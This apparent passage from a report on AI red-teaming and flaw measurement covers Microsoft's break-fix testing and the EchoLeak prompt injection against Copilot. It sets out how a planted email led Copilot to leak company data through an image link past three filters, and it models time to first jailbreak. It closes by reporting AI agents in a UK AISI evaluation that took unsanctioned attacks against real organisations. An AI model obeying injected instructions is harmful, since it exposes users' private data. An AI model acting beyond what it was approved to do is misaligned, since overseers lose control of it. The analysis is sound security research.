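The remedy for an accepted report was a clearer statement of the model's purpose, capabilities and hazards. The model could go on failing in the same way, but users would know about it. This is reasonable when nobody knows how to remove the behaviour, but it makes the number of accepted flaws depend on the documentation. A developer who promises that a model handles medical questions well is open to more reports than one who says that it often gets them wrong, even if the two models are identical.

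Microsoft's red team has the broadest experience of finished products, having tested 100 generative AI products in more than 80 operations. It recommends break-fix cycles, in which testers attack a product, developers repair it, and the testers attack again, until an attack costs more than it is worth. The team believes this work never ends, based on its experience and on the economic argument that even a well-defended product is worth attacking if the prize is large enough.

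Microsoft's account is better evidence that flaws persist than it is for any particular rate of finding them. It describes selected cases and does not report how many flaws each operation found, how long it took to find the first one, or how the results changed when testers returned to the same product. Microsoft also directs its testers towards products it considers risky. Its experience with 100 such products shows that testers keep finding problems in new releases, which would happen even if repairs to the old ones worked well.

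### EchoLeak

Few attacks on a model's behaviour get a CVE record. One exception is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails, chats and documents. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025.

The attack began with an ordinary-looking email from outside the company that contained instructions for Copilot. The employee did not need to open the email or click on anything. If she later asked Copilot about a related subject, it might retrieve the email along with confidential material and follow the instructions. It would then put some of that material into a web address in its answer. Her browser would automatically contact the address to load what looked like a picture, which would send the material to the attacker.

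This was a prompt injection, so part of the flaw lay in the model's behaviour, but several conventional protections also had to fail. Microsoft had a filter to detect hidden instructions in incoming text, another to remove links to outside sites, and a list of sites from which the page could load content. Aim Labs had to get past all three, because any one of them would have stopped the attacker from receiving data by this route if it had held.

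EchoLeak got a CVE number because its result, the exposure of a company's private data, was a familiar security failure. The CVE Program's working group had favoured using the same test to decide which prompt injections get numbers. By then Microsoft also numbered flaws in its cloud services, and it gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the flaw became public in June. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers. Customers did not have to do anything, which is an advantage over the usual software patch that many users install late or never, but they had to rely on Microsoft's word that the fix worked.

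The single record does not show how many protections failed. Its public description is one sentence about command injection and disclosure of information. Microsoft could have repaired the filter for instructions, the filter for links and the list of permitted sites separately, so an analyst applying the counting rule strictly could argue for three records. An analyst could equally argue for one, since there was one attack with one result.

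The CVE entry for EchoLeak also doesn't show which weaknesses remained after the fix. Blocking the route by which data left the company does not stop the model from following instructions in an email. If someone found another route, the attack would get a second CVE number, and the list would appear to contain two unrelated flaws. Aim Labs argued that the underlying problem, an assistant that mixes untrusted text with privileged data, also affects other companies' products. EchoLeak added no CVE entries for those products because the report did not demonstrate an attack on them.

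### What effort to first failure measures

OpenAI, Microsoft's red team and FAR.AI all aim to raise or measure the effort an attack takes. Testers who measure effort to first failure can stop as soon as one attack works, so they avoid the kind of argument that arose over how many flaws EchoLeak contained. It is less clear what a higher effort figure implies about the flaws that remain.

In the simplest model, an expert finds flaw number i at a rate b_i per hour, whichever other flaws are present. The average time to the first find is then:

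T = 1 / (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_N).

A hypothetical chatbot has 5 easy flaws, each of which an expert finds at a rate of 1 per hour, and 1,000 hard ones, each found at a rate of 0.0001 per hour. The rates add up to 5.1 per hour, so an expert breaks the chatbot after about 12 minutes on average. If the developers repair the 5 easy flaws, the total rate falls to 0.1 per hour and the average time rises to 10 hours. Breaking the chatbot then takes about fifty times as long, although 99.5 per cent of the flaws remain.

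These invented figures resemble UK AISI's 10 minutes and 7 hours. The real improvement could have come from removing a few well-known jailbreaks, removing most of the jailbreaks that exist, or making all of them harder to find. Each of these changes delays an attacker, so which one occurred may not matter much to someone deciding whether to release the chatbot, but it matters a great deal to someone asking whether the flaws are running out. Measuring the times to the second, third and tenth failure, with a repair after each, would help distinguish these explanations.

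The measure also covers only the time the first attacker needs. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes, as UK AISI's expert did with the first of the two systems. A system that takes 10 hours to break and an hour to repair may be safer than one that takes 100 hours to break and a month to repair. OpenAI says it keeps a rapid response team for this reason, but it doesn't publish the repair times needed for such a comparison.

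Test results depend on the attacker's tools, even when the product stays the same. The clearest evidence comes from conventional software. Irregular, a security laboratory that tests AI models' ability to attack, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all of Irregular's tests, Astra's cost per success was roughly a third of Sol's. By this measure, the software became much easier to break between July and September, even if its code did not change. An AI product's results would similarly go out of date when a better automated attack appeared.

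In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and build an attack that gave a local user greater privileges. That figure is a machine's working time, whereas UK AISI's 7 hours for a chatbot is a person's, so the two figures do not show that the systems are about equally secure. The results also differed, because the first attack broke the operating system's separation between users, while the second obtained text that the chatbot's developer had tried to withhold. UK AISI notes that a model's compliance does not establish that its answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

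A fairer test would give the same team the same number of hours on a browser and on an AI assistant, with the same goal, such as stealing a file from a user's computer. EchoLeak suggests that some goals apply to both kinds of system, since an attacker can steal a company's documents through a faulty mail server as well as through Copilot. Other AI failures have no equivalent in conventional software. The choice of harm alone can also change the result thirtyfold, as it did in Davies's figures for biological misuse and other content.

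Some failures involve no attacker, so there is no attacker effort to measure. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A later investigation examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack that nobody had approved. This did not require an outsider to find a jailbreak or hide an instruction in an email, so a test that recorded how long an expert needed to break the model's safeguards would not have detected it.
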